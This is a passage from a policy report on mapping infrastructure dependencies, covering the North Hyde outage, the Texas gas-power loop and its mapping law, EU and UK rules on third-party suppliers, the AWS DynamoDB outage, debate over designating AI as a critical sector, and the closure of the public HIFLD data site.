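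Even if a network company knew that a customer was critical, it could do little with that information in an emergency, because its licence requires it to treat customers equally. A water treatment works has no better claim to early reconnection than a furniture shop. The rule protects customers from favouritism, but it also gives the company less reason to ask which of them are critical.

NESO made 12 recommendations, of which numbers 9 to 12 concern how critical infrastructure depends on energy. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) answered them in November 2025 with a list of actions, owners and deadlines. The table pairs the four recommendations with the main actions in DESNZ's *NESO’s North Hyde report* (2025).

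| No. | NESO's recommendation | Main actions in response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Critical operators and energy networks talk openly and reach a shared understanding of how secure each site's supply is | An energy industry group publishes continuity guidelines for critical sites | Spring 2026 |
| 10 | Critical operators set up a procedure for dealing with planned and unplanned changes in resilience | The industry group writes guidance on managing major incidents; DESNZ sets out principles for sharing information between sectors | Winter 2025/26 |
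| 11 | NESO and the government develop an overall view of how critical infrastructure relies on energy | NESO reviews the method for deciding which energy infrastructure is critical; NESO and DESNZ look for ways to streamline the mapping of dependencies | Spring 2026 |
| 12 | Operators, government and regulators take a more structured approach, for example through standards for keeping a site going after the loss of an energy asset | DESNZ considers options for all critical sectors; Ofgem talks to other regulators about incentives to invest | Winter 2025/26 and spring 2026 |

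Recommendation 9 would have the operators at both ends of a dependency talk to each other. An airport could tell its network company that it needs half a day to recover from losing a supply, and the company could explain how likely that loss is. Under recommendation 10, they would keep each other informed of changes, such as a transformer going out of service for repairs and leaving less equipment in reserve. Recommendation 11 is closer to a dependency map, because NESO and the government would have to gather and compare what is known about many sites.

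The response is weaker than the recommendations. Most of the actions are guidelines, reviews or commitments to consider something, and none requires a network company to ask critical customers what would happen if they lost power. On mapping, NESO and DESNZ promised only to "scope options" for streamlining the current work, not to finish it. NESO will also review all critical gas and electricity infrastructure in 2026, but a list of critical energy sites won't by itself show who relies on them.

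Britain has also tried guidance before. After a power cut disconnected 1.5 million customers in August 2019, the energy industry wrote advice on power resilience for essential services, and government departments circulated it to the critical sectors. That advice had been available for years when the fire broke out at North Hyde, and the new guidelines will build on it.

DESNZ has a decent argument for leaving much of the work to each sector. No electricity system is immune to failure, and a site with its own backup can survive a power cut even if nobody had mapped the cause. Three large data centres also lost their supplies from North Hyde, and all kept operating on their own generators. But to decide how much backup to buy, a site has to ask its supplier how long an outage might last. An airport with hundreds of connected systems is probably much harder to run on generators than a data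 centre.

National Grid has voluntarily started reviewing the resilience of some strategically important customers. NESO thought this work would be far more valuable if other network owners, Ofgem and the government coordinated it. DESNZ said it would consider by summer 2026 whether to change the law to let electricity companies treat critical infrastructure differently from other customers.

That decision is tied to a wider Energy Resilience Strategy. As energy minister, Michael Shanks promised Parliament in *North Hyde Substation Outage Review* (2025) that the strategy would be published in 2026. In June 2026 he told Parliament that he expected it in the autumn (*Energy Supply*), and in August Rhodes still called it forthcoming (*Britain cannot afford a postcode lottery in energy resilience*, 2026). Progress on the individual actions is hard to follow from outside, because the industry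 group reports quarterly to a board that DESNZ chairs and the plan does not commit to publishing those updates.

### The loop in Texas

The plan has a separate action for customers that the energy system itself needs to keep connected, such as gas facilities that run on electricity. Goodwillie (2025), of National Gas Transmission, which runs Britain's main gas pipelines, described work with NESO on a tool for deciding which customers to cut off in an emergency. The two organisations also want to better understand how emergency measures affect gas and electricity together. In Texas in February 2021, electricity companies had to decide which customers to cut off without the information they needed.

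Many power stations in Texas burn gas, and some of the equipment that extracts the gas, processes it and pushes it through pipelines runs on electricity. Winter Storm Uri froze equipment in both industries just as people turned up their heating. When power stations can't meet demand, the grid operator orders local electricity companies to disconnect some customers so that the whole grid doesn't collapse. The companies usually try to rotate these cuts, known as load shedding, so that nobody is without power for too long. But if a company disconnects a gas compressor, a power station may run short of fuel and generate less. The grid operator then has to order more cuts, which may hit more compressors.

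To prevent this, an electricity company keeps a list of critical loads, which are customers it tries to keep connected during load shedding. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, jointly investigated the blackouts and reported in November 2021 that nobody had identified most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed as critical loads. Gas companies could apply for the status but did not have to. The electricity companies were following load-shedding plans that did not distinguish between a gas plant and a shopping centre.

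A small calculation shows how much such a loop could matter. Suppose that a fictional region is 1,000 megawatts short of electricity, and that every 100 megawatts of cuts disables enough gas equipment to cost the power stations another 30. The first 1,000 megawatts of cuts make 300 more necessary, those make another 90 necessary, and so on. The total approaches

1,000 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1,430 megawatts

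If the electricity companies spare the gas equipment, they can stop at 1,000. This is the same sum of shrinking losses as in Haimes and Jiang's model, with one loop between two services.

Nobody knows the real figure that should replace 0.3. The federal inquiry, which covered Texas and neighbouring states, attributed 43.3% of the decline in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather and 21.5% to power losses at gas facilities. But the second figure includes both facilities that lost power because the storm brought down a line and those that an electricity company switched off on purpose, and only the deliberate cuts belong to the loop. To separate the two, investigators would have needed to match each gas facility to the line that served it and find out when and why that line went dead. Measuring the problem therefore required much of the same information that could have prevented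 it.

Even complete records might not show how much gas was lost because of the power cuts. A gas well that lost power at midnight might have frozen by two in the morning anyway, in which case the power cut only brought the loss forward by two hours. The loop made a severe shortage worse by an unknown amount, but it was not the main cause of the blackouts, since frozen equipment at the power stations caused more of their failures than fuel shortages did. The industry could still have avoided the loop's part in the disaster with a better list.

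### How Texas built its map

The Texas legislature responded within months. Two laws passed in 2021, Senate Bill 3 and House Bill 3648, told the state's electricity and gas regulators to agree on a process for designating critical gas facilities. Senate Bill 3 also set up a committee to map the "electricity supply chain", meaning the power system and the gas infrastructure that fuels it, by 1 September 2022. Its original members were the heads of four organisations:

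- the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity
- the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name
- the Division of Emergency Management
- the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state

In its first account of the work, the *Mapping Report* (2022), the committee reported that the Public Utility Commission and the Railroad Commission had signed a memorandum of understanding allowing them to share confidential data, and were still arranging for ERCOT and the emergency managers to join. Much of ERCOT's data was confidential under its own rules, and the two industries' data had to be combined in a single database. That winter, the electricity companies still relied on voluntary applications to learn which gas facilities were critical.

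The Texas Electricity Supply Chain Security and Mapping Committee approved its first map in April 2022, several months ahead of the deadline. According to its 2025 report, staff combined the agencies' own records with data from electricity companies, a commercial supplier and a federal open database. For the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, they have gradually replaced the commercial and federal data with data directly from the electricity companies.

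The map needs arrows in both directions. For those running from gas to power, the Railroad Commission could start from its pipeline records, and by November 2021 its staff had a preliminary map of the pipelines that directly serve power stations. The arrows from power to gas require more cooperation:

1. The operator of a critical gas facility files a form with the Railroad Commission. It gives the facility's location, output and contact details, along with a premise identifier, the number that identifies its electricity connection.
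2. The operator emails the same form to its electricity company, which has ten days to check that it is complete and must confirm the facility's status in writing.
3. The Railroad Commission shares the information with the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT.
4. The committee sends the electricity companies lists of premise identifiers, and the companies look up the local lines that serve them.
5. Mapping staff at the Public Utility Commission convert everything to one format and add it to the database.

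An arrow from power to gas therefore represents a match between a facility in the gas regulator's records and a connection in an electricity company's. A facility that doesn't meet the definition of critical may also apply for the status if a critical facility can't operate without it. This is sensible, but it relies on the applicant knowing that the other facility depends on it.

The operator of a facility on the map must prepare it for extreme weather and cannot apply for an exemption, while the electricity company must give critical gas facilities priority during an energy emergency. The two requirements belong together because electricity is of little use to a gas plant that has frozen. The electricity company must also tell the operator that critical status does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply, so a sensible operator would still consider backup power.

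The law requires at least one update a year. The committee chose two, one by 1 December for the winter storms and one by 1 June for the hurricanes. This schedule is clearer than any in the published descriptions of the British and American national programmes. The timing also makes sense because planners will most want current data just before the seasons when the grid is most likely to fail.

Another law, Senate Bill 1093, added roads and water and wastewater treatment plants to the map in 2023 and put the head of the state's transportation department on the committee. Repair crews need a passable road to reach a broken compressor, and road crews can now receive information about critical sites during an emergency. The state's environmental regulator supplies the data on water plants. However, the committee describes matching premise identifiers to local power lines only for gas facilities,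 so the map may not show which lines supply the water plants. In that case, an emergency manager could see that a plant is in an area with a power cut, but not whether the plant's own line is dead.

### What the Texas map still lacks

In January 2025, almost three years after approving the first map, the mapping committee reported that it still had difficulty obtaining data on the distribution lines that serve critical gas facilities and mapping them. These local lines carry electricity from a substation to a customer. They were the most important links in the loop of 2021, because an electricity company that doesn't know which line feeds a compressor may cut the compressor's power by accident.

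The Public Utility Commission has no direct access to the electricity companies' maps of their local lines, so the committee has to ask each company for the ones it needs. This works only if the premise identifier is right. If a fictional gas operator, Juniper Gas, swapped two digits of the identifier, the gas regulator would have a correct record of the compressor and the electricity company would have a correct record of the line, but nothing would link the two records. When an identifier is wrong, the electricity company's staff look for other clues to the right one, and the operator then has to resubmit it. The 2023 law made electricity companies provide digital maps of their service areas, which has shortened the work. The committee did not say how many facilities it had matched to their lines.

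After the storm, far more gas facilities registered as critical loads than before, which created the opposite problem of too many customers on the critical list. Each facility had a good reason to register, but the more customers an electricity company protects, the fewer are left to share the cuts.

A company with 100 equal circuits might be ordered to keep 20 of them switched off at any given time. If it protects 10 that serve critical customers, it can rotate the cuts among the other 90, and each will be off about 22% of the time. If it protects 60, the other 40 will each be off half the time. If it protects 85, only 15 are left, so it must also switch off five circuits on its critical list. It then has to choose among critical customers during an emergency, which the list was meant to prevent.

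The electricity companies raised this concern and worked with the gas industry on a way to rank facilities. In January 2022, Public Utility Commission staff issued guidance that sorts gas facilities into priority levels but leaves each company to write criteria for its own system. The main principle for gas is to keep as much fuel as possible flowing to power stations. The Railroad Commission also narrowed its definition in a rule that took effect that November, raising the output at which a gas well counts as critical. This should have removed many small wells from the list.

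CISA's advisers had made a similar complaint, that 55 national functions were unranked and so all counted as equally critical. Part of the problem is missing information about how facilities depend on one another. A form that identifies a gas plant as critical doesn't show the electricity company how many power stations would lose fuel without it, or whether another plant could take over. Without those facts, the company can't rank its customers by what depends on them, so it has to rank them by type and size, which are easier to record but less closely related to the harm a power cut would do.

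Access to the map is also restricted. An electricity company can get view-only access to the critical gas facilities in its own service area by signing a non-disclosure agreement. A gas operator can ask to see its own infrastructure. This limits what an outsider could learn from any one company, but the access is enough for many local decisions.

Some dependencies cross the boundaries between service areas, though. For example, a hypothetical utility called Alder Electric might serve a town with a gas-fired power station, while the compressor that supplies the station is in the area of a neighboring utility, Birch Electric. Birch can see the compressor on the map but not how much Alder's customers depend on the power station. Alder can't see the compressor, so it can't warn Birch not to switch it off. State officials who can see the whole map would have to notice the connection and tell Birch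 in time. That may well work, but it makes the officials a bottleneck when they are busiest.

### Why nobody had asked

Nobody put the missing facts together, mostly for legal and commercial reasons. The facts themselves were not especially obscure. Heathrow had written its recovery time into a plan, and the Texas electricity companies already had the gas facilities as customers.

Contracts between operators describe the service and little else. Heathrow had a connection agreement with SSEN Distribution, but under Britain's standard terms a right to a connection does not include a right to a live supply at all times. NESO notes that commercial customers can negotiate special arrangements, but these cannot override the network company's legal obligations. In Texas, an account number was often crucial to identifying a gas plant, but before the storm nobody had a reason to compare account numbers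 with a list of plants.

Confidentiality makes it harder for operators to learn about one another. A British operator that knows it is critical can't assume that its electricity supplier knows too, and the supplier has no list to consult. In Texas, an electricity company may not release information about a critical gas customer without permission from the customer or the Public Utility Commission, except to a few organisations that help run or regulate the system. Both restrictions protect information that an attacker might want, but they also mean that two companies that would benefit from talking may first have to check whether they are allowed to.

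The Public Utility Commission supervised the electricity companies and the Railroad Commission supervised the gas companies, so each could ask detailed questions about its own industry and still miss the connection between the two. British airports and electricity networks also have different regulators. NESO could not fully establish which bodies were responsible for enforcing one set of British rules on electricity safety and continuity of supply, apart from the safety aspects, which the Health and Safety Executive covers.

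The most important reason was probably that nobody had a duty to ask or tell. Once the Texas legislature required a map, the agencies dealt with the other obstacles fairly quickly. The law took effect in June 2021, the two regulators had an agreement on confidential data by January 2022, and the first map was ready that April. The rules that followed the law also required a gas operator with a critical facility to identify itself to both its regulator and its electricity company, rather than wait to be asked.

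The comparison with Britain is somewhat unfair, because Texas began with two industries and a recent disaster that had shown which connection to look for, whereas Britain has 13 critical sectors to connect. The wrong premise identifiers show that a duty to report doesn't guarantee good data, and the committee's 2025 report doesn't test whether the map would have kept the gas flowing in 2021. But Texas also gave its electricity companies a reason to want the information, because they must use it when they decide whom to cut off. Unless the government changes the rules, a British network company that asked all its customers the same questions would still have to treat them equally when the power failed.

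## Dependencies on cloud and AI suppliers

Heathrow's planners at least knew which substation supplied the airport, but a company that rents software over the internet often can't tell whose computers the software runs on. The computers may belong to a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and storage, and the software's maker could switch providers overnight without its customers noticing.

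The customer's contract names only the first supplier, so it doesn't help much in identifying the others. Here are three fictional banks and the companies behind one service at each.

| Bank | Service | Direct supplier | Supplier's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch Bank | Payments software | Quillpay | Tern Cloud |
| Rowan Bank | Fraud checks | Ferrow | Tern Cloud |
| Hazel Bank | Data storage | Tern Cloud | The owner of Tern's data centre |

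All three depend on Tern Cloud, although the contracts show only Hazel's dependence, and none of them can find this out from its own files. Larch could pay for a second payments company as a backup and be no safer, because that company also runs on Tern.

### The European register of information

The fullest legal attempt to map such chains is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It is also one of the reasons that banks are exempt from the risk assessment under the EU's directive on critical entities. Every firm must keep a register of all its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services, using templates that the European Commission adopted in late 2024. For a service that supports a critical or important function, a bank has to enter, among other things:

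- the supplier's name, identification code and parent company, and what the bank pays it
- the function that the service supports, and how quickly the bank needs that function back after a failure
- the countries where the supplier provides the service and keeps the data
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the bank has a plan for leaving it

A bank that fills in the templates properly has recorded most of what an edge on a dependency map needs to carry.

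A bank must list only the direct supplier of an ordinary service, but for a critical or important function it must also list the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, meaning those whose failure would damage the service's security or continuity. The direct supplier gets rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on, with no fixed limit. Larch would therefore have to enter Tern Cloud at rank 2, since payments are almost certainly a critical or important function. It would have to learn about Tern from Quillpay, which would have to ask Tern about any subcontractors further down the chain.

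The chain in the register ends at the data centre because electricity is not an ICT service. A supervisor could learn from the register that many banks rely on the same data centre, but not which substation supplies it.

Firms send their registers to their national supervisors, who pass them on to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The ESAs can merge the registers because all firms use the same templates and codes. Merging the three fictional registers would show that Tern Cloud serves all three banks, but only if each bank had entered the right code for Tern. Texas had the same problem with matching records when it tried to link gas plants to power lines.

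The ESAs tested the process in 2024 with volunteer firms. The consultancy EY reports that the trial gathered more than 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 suppliers, and that only 6.5% of the submissions passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the rest failed five checks or fewer. Most of the registers were also incomplete. Firms reported 18,000 functions and rated 80% of them critical, but EY expected that share to change because many firms may have entered their critical functions first.

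That was a rehearsal for the first compulsory collection, in spring 2025. Missing codes are easier to fix than missing suppliers, but the ESAs' announcement of how they used the 2025 registers gives no pass rate, so it is hard to tell how much the data had improved. Even a pass rate would answer only part of that question. Automatic checks can catch an empty field or an invalid code, but if Quillpay never mentioned Tern Cloud, Larch's register could pass all 116 checks with Tern missing.

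### From registers to critical suppliers

The ESAs used the merged registers to decide which suppliers needed direct supervision. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they collected the registers, assessed with national supervisors how critical each supplier was, and then notified the suppliers they considered critical. Those suppliers could object before the final decision.

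The assessment rests on four criteria, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). DORA's text lists them as how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. Reliance through a subcontractor also counts, since a company like Tern Cloud would otherwise seem to matter only to Hazel.

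On 18 November 2025 the ESAs published a list of 19 critical suppliers. *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, by the law firm TLT, reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. The ESAs now examine whether these companies manage their own risks properly. The banks have the 19 names but not the merged registers, so Larch still could not look up who else depends on Tern.

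It is uncertain how much the designations will achieve. Some of the companies on the list are EU subsidiaries of American groups, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over the cloud providers. A subsidiary in Dublin can answer questions about its own governance, but it may run on software maintained by engineers in Seattle.

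There is better evidence that the ESAs are right to focus on third parties. Their first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed about a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). In autumn 2026, the ESAs also counted external dependencies among the financial system's key vulnerabilities (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies*, 2026).

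In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on managing the risks from banks' non-ICT suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). These replace guidelines from 2019 that covered only outsourcing.

### The British regime

In Britain the Treasury designates "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It named five more on 17 November 2026, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee these suppliers.

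DORA requires customers to describe their suppliers, and the ESAs then work out which suppliers matter most. The British regulators' rules instead require a designated supplier to map the people, technology and other companies behind each of its important services, within a year of designation. Tern Cloud knows far more about its own dependencies than Larch Bank does, so the British approach should produce a better picture of the lower part of the chain. But the regulators get this picture only for suppliers they already know to be critical. Registers like DORA's are good for finding the others, such as an obscure company on which fifty payments firms depend, so the two approaches would work well together.

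### The AWS outage of October 2025

A failure at AWS shows how much even a complete register could leave out. AWS described the failure in detail in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. All times here are Pacific.

Late on 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB lost its network addresses in one of AWS's American regions. Two copies of the automated program that kept those addresses up to date had got out of step. One applied an old set of addresses, and the other then deleted that set because it was old. From 11:48 pm, neither customers nor AWS's own services could open new connections to DynamoDB there.

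Engineers found the cause within an hour and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. The disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, because other AWS services had depended on the database and did not recover when it did:

1. The system that starts new virtual servers used DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines underneath. When the database returned, so many machines tried to register again that their attempts timed out and joined the queue once more. AWS had no established procedure for this. Servers that were already running were unaffected.
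2. Once new servers could start, a backlog delayed their network settings.
3. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, tested the new servers before the settings had arrived. They took some healthy equipment out of service, put it back when the next test succeeded, and then took it out again.
4. Services that relied on the load balancers failed for a second time. People who phoned companies using AWS's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence.

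Server launches took more than eleven hours longer to recover fully than the database they depended on. A planner who knew only that launches depended on the database would have expected both to come back at about the same time.

The most instructive failure was a smaller one, in the data analysis service Redshift. AWS divides its services into regions, partly so that a fault in one does not affect the others. But for about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not run Redshift queries if they signed in with a common type of AWS account. A defect made Redshift use a system in the affected American region to look up which groups each user belonged to. Customers who signed in with Redshift's own local accounts had no trouble.

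Very likely no customer had recorded this dependency. A European bank that used Redshift in a European region would have correctly listed AWS as the supplier and a European country as the location. But the dependency ran between two AWS services, and contracts don't describe that level of detail. AWS calls the dependency a defect, so it may not have been on AWS's own diagrams either. A supplier can find such a link by recording which systems its software contacts, or by switching one system off in a test and seeing what else stops.

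Many customers could not even report the problem. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account details then returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users until 2:40 am.

AWS had an obvious interest in how its account of the outage was received, but the account is frank about the company's mistakes. It gives no estimate of how many customers lost service or what that cost them. Such an estimate would require knowing what each customer used AWS for, which AWS itself may not know.

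### AI as a supplier and a customer

AI services lengthen these chains. A waterworks might buy a scheduling tool from a small software company that sends requests to an AI company's model, which runs on servers rented from a cloud provider. A European bank that uses a similar tool for a critical function should list all three companies in its register. None of the 19 suppliers that the ESAs designated in 2025 mainly develops AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds.

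*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that infrastructure is coming to depend on AI, which already depends on infrastructure. AI helps to manage power grids, transport and communications networks, and it needs data centres, electricity, water and telecoms. The paper also argues that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks, and that the time to act is short because changes will become very expensive once AI is built into control systems.

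Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher now, because a faulty model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could leave people without power or water.

This mutual dependence can form a loop like the one in Texas. If a power company plans its repairs with an AI service that runs in a data centre powered by the company's own network, a blackout could cut off the tool the company needs to restore power. Working backup generators reduce this risk, and the three data centres that lost their supply from North Hyde had them. The risk would become serious if a blackout lasted longer than the generators' diesel supply.

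Their most important point may be that people will have fewer opportunities to step in as AI replaces human labour. In the fictional waterworks, the scheduling tool is a convenience in its first year, because the employees who used to write the pump schedules still work there and can do it again. Ten years later they have retired. The software is the same, but the correct entry under "substitute" has changed from "staff can do it by hand" to "none". Nobody bought or installed anything that would have prompted an update to the map.

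It is harder to establish how far this has already gone. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, collects a good deal of evidence that organisations *use* AI. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees reported using it at least several times a week. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and the energy industry has long analysed grid data with machine learning.

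The surveys are already old, and use has surely grown since. An AI service is a dependency that matters in an emergency only if it supports something that would stop or get much worse without it. If an office loses its chatbot for a day, for example, people can write their own emails. The surveys did not measure how many uses meet this condition.

The federal government required the agencies responsible for each critical sector to assess the sector's risks from AI. GAO reviewed the assessments and found gaps in DHS's guidance and template for them, including on how to identify potential risks and judge their severity. DHS agreed to fix the gaps. The finding supports the claim in *Load-Bearing* that safeguards are behind, since an agency that has trouble identifying risks cannot credibly say they are under control.

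AI can also disrupt infrastructure that doesn't depend on an AI supplier. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, mentions reports that hurried fixes for software flaws that AI had found caused recent outages in aviation and banking. Neither a bank's register nor a map of AI suppliers would have included that risk.

### Should AI be a critical sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation blames part of the ignorance about these dependencies on AI's legal status. Because AI is not among the 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors, the group argues, it has no asset mapping, no formal way for companies and government to coordinate or share information, and no protection standards to match its importance. The group wants the president to designate AI as a sector and Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards.

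The report applies a test that CISA proposed for new sectors. The criteria are that the assets, systems or networks share a common function, that their disruption would be debilitating, that existing rules are failing to manage their risks, and that designation would bring real benefits. The group's proposed AI sector is broad, covering model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips, platforms that deliver AI to users, and power generation at data centre sites.

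The argument for treating all this together is that only a few companies make the models that everyone else builds on, so one flaw could spread to many sectors at once. This is the same problem as with Tern Cloud, except that the supplier is an AI company.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, disputes that AI is a sector. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as something infrastructure produces, and says the things that make it work, such as data centres and communications, are "probably critical". His objection is in line with CISA's more selective approach to protecting infrastructure. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making only AI data centres the 17th sector, which fits his view of AI better, and giving CISA more money and staff. But a map of data centres would leave out the models,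 and a model could begin giving bad answers in fifty waterworks while every data centre was running normally.

Others doubt that designation would work. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects departments to fight over which would lead, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Advocates for space systems and cloud computing have also sought designation, and Hayden recalls how hard it was to agree on which department should be responsible for space. He also points out that under ANCHOR-CI, the new advisory framework, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors.

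Bob Kolasky, who wrote *Load-Bearing* with Pendleton and Levite, used to run the CISA centre that published the 55 national functions. He expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated, but told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". He seems to care more about mapping than designation. In *From Code to Concrete*, he had already called for mapping and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible before a failure makes this unavoidable.

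Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead the new sector, which would give more work to an agency that has lost almost a third of its staff. CISA is also not on the White House's AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Boguslaw raises a civil-liberties objection, citing sources he does not name. They say designation would mainly serve to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI, by making it easier for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for designation on security grounds. Still, "information sharing" is a loose term, and a law could easily cover more than technical data. Mapping dependencies requires information about contracts, software and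 buildings, so Congress could ask for that and exclude information about protesters.

The group is right that nobody has a good public account of what the AI industry depends on or who depends on it. Its explanation is less convincing. Water has been a designated sector for many years, yet water officials told GAO that the national list did not account for what the listed facilities needed. DORA requires European banks to record the AI suppliers behind their critical functions, even though the EU has no designated AI sector. American operators could be given the same duty before anyone agrees on what the AI sector is.

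## What is public, what is restricted, and what secrecy costs

A duty to record dependencies helps only the people who can read the record. Few facts about infrastructure are completely public or completely secret, and different rules often apply to facts about the same site. In the United States, information about the substation that feeds the fictional town's waterworks could sit in four layers:

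- Open data: anyone can find the substation on a map, or see it from the road.
- Data for approved users: emergency managers who sign an agreement can see details that the government has bought from a commercial supplier or marked for official use only.
- Legally protected information: the law exempts the power company's engineering drawings, and its own study of what might go wrong, from public-records requests.
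- Classified information: if the substation were important enough for CISA's national list, only officials with clearance could read its entry.

Two American schemes provide much of the legal protection. One, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, covers material that a company chooses to give DHS. Congress created it in 2002 because companies were reluctant to describe their weaknesses to a department that might have to make them public. Once DHS accepts a submission, officials cannot release it under public-records laws, and neither regulators nor opponents in a civil lawsuit can use it against the company. But companies don't have to submit anything, and their submissions are unlikely to include dependencies they haven't noticed.

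Critical Energy Infrastructure Information is engineering detail about energy systems that could help someone plan an attack. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can withhold it from the public but share it with people who identify themselves, explain why they need it, and promise not to pass it on. The definition excludes information that only gives a facility's general location, so it would not cover the address of the town's substation, though it would probably cover how much power the substation's transformers can carry.

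### The rise and fall of HIFLD Open

The best-known open collection was Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD) Open, a DHS website. It grew out of the confusion after the September 11 attacks, when federal agencies discovered they had no shared map of the country's infrastructure. In early exercises, two agencies' maps could show the same power plant a mile apart, according to Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data*, an openly admiring history of the website. From 2002, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sponsored a common collection, which officials received on discs marked "for official use only."

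On 24 February 2016, DHS made part of that collection public online. The mapping company Esri, whose software ran the site, said DHS wanted every citizen to have an active role in security. Emergency services welcomed the site. A fire official from Fairfax County, Virginia, said it would add regional data to what his department already had, according to *Department of Homeland Security Makes Infrastructure Data More Readily Available*, published by the NAPSG Foundation, a non-profit that helps emergency services use digital maps. Researchers, city planners and businesses also came to rely on the site, and responders used the wider HIFLD collection during hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria.

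In June 2025 DHS announced that it would close the public HIFLD site, and it did so on 26 August. NSGIC (2025), the national council of the states' mapping officials, had written to DHS that HIFLD and its related platforms were "indispensable tools". The closure notice in NAPSG Foundation's *News & Notes* (2025) gives no reason. Project Geospatial reports the official explanation that hosting the site was no longer a priority for DHS's mission, which does not mention attackers. Bill Dollins, a contractor who worked on HIFLD in its early days, made a similar point when he called the public site a "nice to have" from the perspective of the core security mission, which could continue without it.

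Published counts of the site's datasets range from about 250 to more than 500, mainly because people counted different things at different times. The site opened with 274 of the programme's more than 500 datasets, and Esri rounded the 274 down to "over 250". NGA (2022) counted more than 455 layers when it handed the programme over to DHS, but that figure also covered the whole programme, including the restricted part. Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* gives about 300 for the public site at the end of its life, while a slide in NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* gives more than 500, and neither explains its figure.

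Donnelly's *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived* reports that volunteers had archived 415 layers by the end of 2025, which is the best count available. They downloaded what they could before the site went offline, then made an inventory to find what they had missed. The site's own total could have been slightly different, because students tracked down some of the missing datasets separately.

### What the closure changed

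Government officials lost much less than everyone else. A restricted version, HIFLD Secure, is still running, and DHS added some layers to it that had existed only on the public site. Users need an approved data use agreement, a federal sponsor, and either a government identity card or a federal login account. A city's mapping office can probably meet those conditions with some effort. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Beyond Preservation* identifies non-profits, researchers and academics as the groups DHS left without a replacement.

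The loss of public layers created work even for officials who qualify for the restricted version. New Orleans had used the public site to check the city's own records and to see hospitals, ports and refineries across the parish line. In Oregon, Daniel Stoelb's team at the state's emergency management department went through the list of discontinued layers, set aside those with nothing in Oregon and looked for a current source for each of the others. They also asked state agencies whether they had anything better, and saved a copy of any layer that no longer had a public source. Stoelb thought the work had strengthened the department's ties with its partners, and it drew attention to local data that may be better than the national version. But it is a lot of work for fifty states to do separately what one federal office used to do for all of them.

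The closure could not withdraw the information. Most of the layers came from other federal agencies, which still publish them. The volunteers' archive is public, and Public Environmental Data Partners' *HIFLD Next* describes a new civil-society portal built on the same 400-odd layers. Anyone who downloaded a file between 2016 and 2025 still has it.

The archive cannot stay current. Donnelly expects it to be useful for a couple of years and mainly of historical interest after that. Outdated data is a bigger problem for a planner than for an attacker. Substations rarely move, so an attacker could find one almost as easily with an old file as with a new one, but an emergency manager has to know that a hospital closed last month. The public site was not always current either, and *HIFLD Next* mentions that the site's hospital layer had gone stale.

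### RAND's count of useful maps

DHS did not claim that the site had helped attackers, but other governments have worried that public maps could help them, and American agencies took many of their own maps offline after September 11. NGA asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how much such maps would help attackers. RAND published its findings in *Mapping the Risks* (2004), by John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues.

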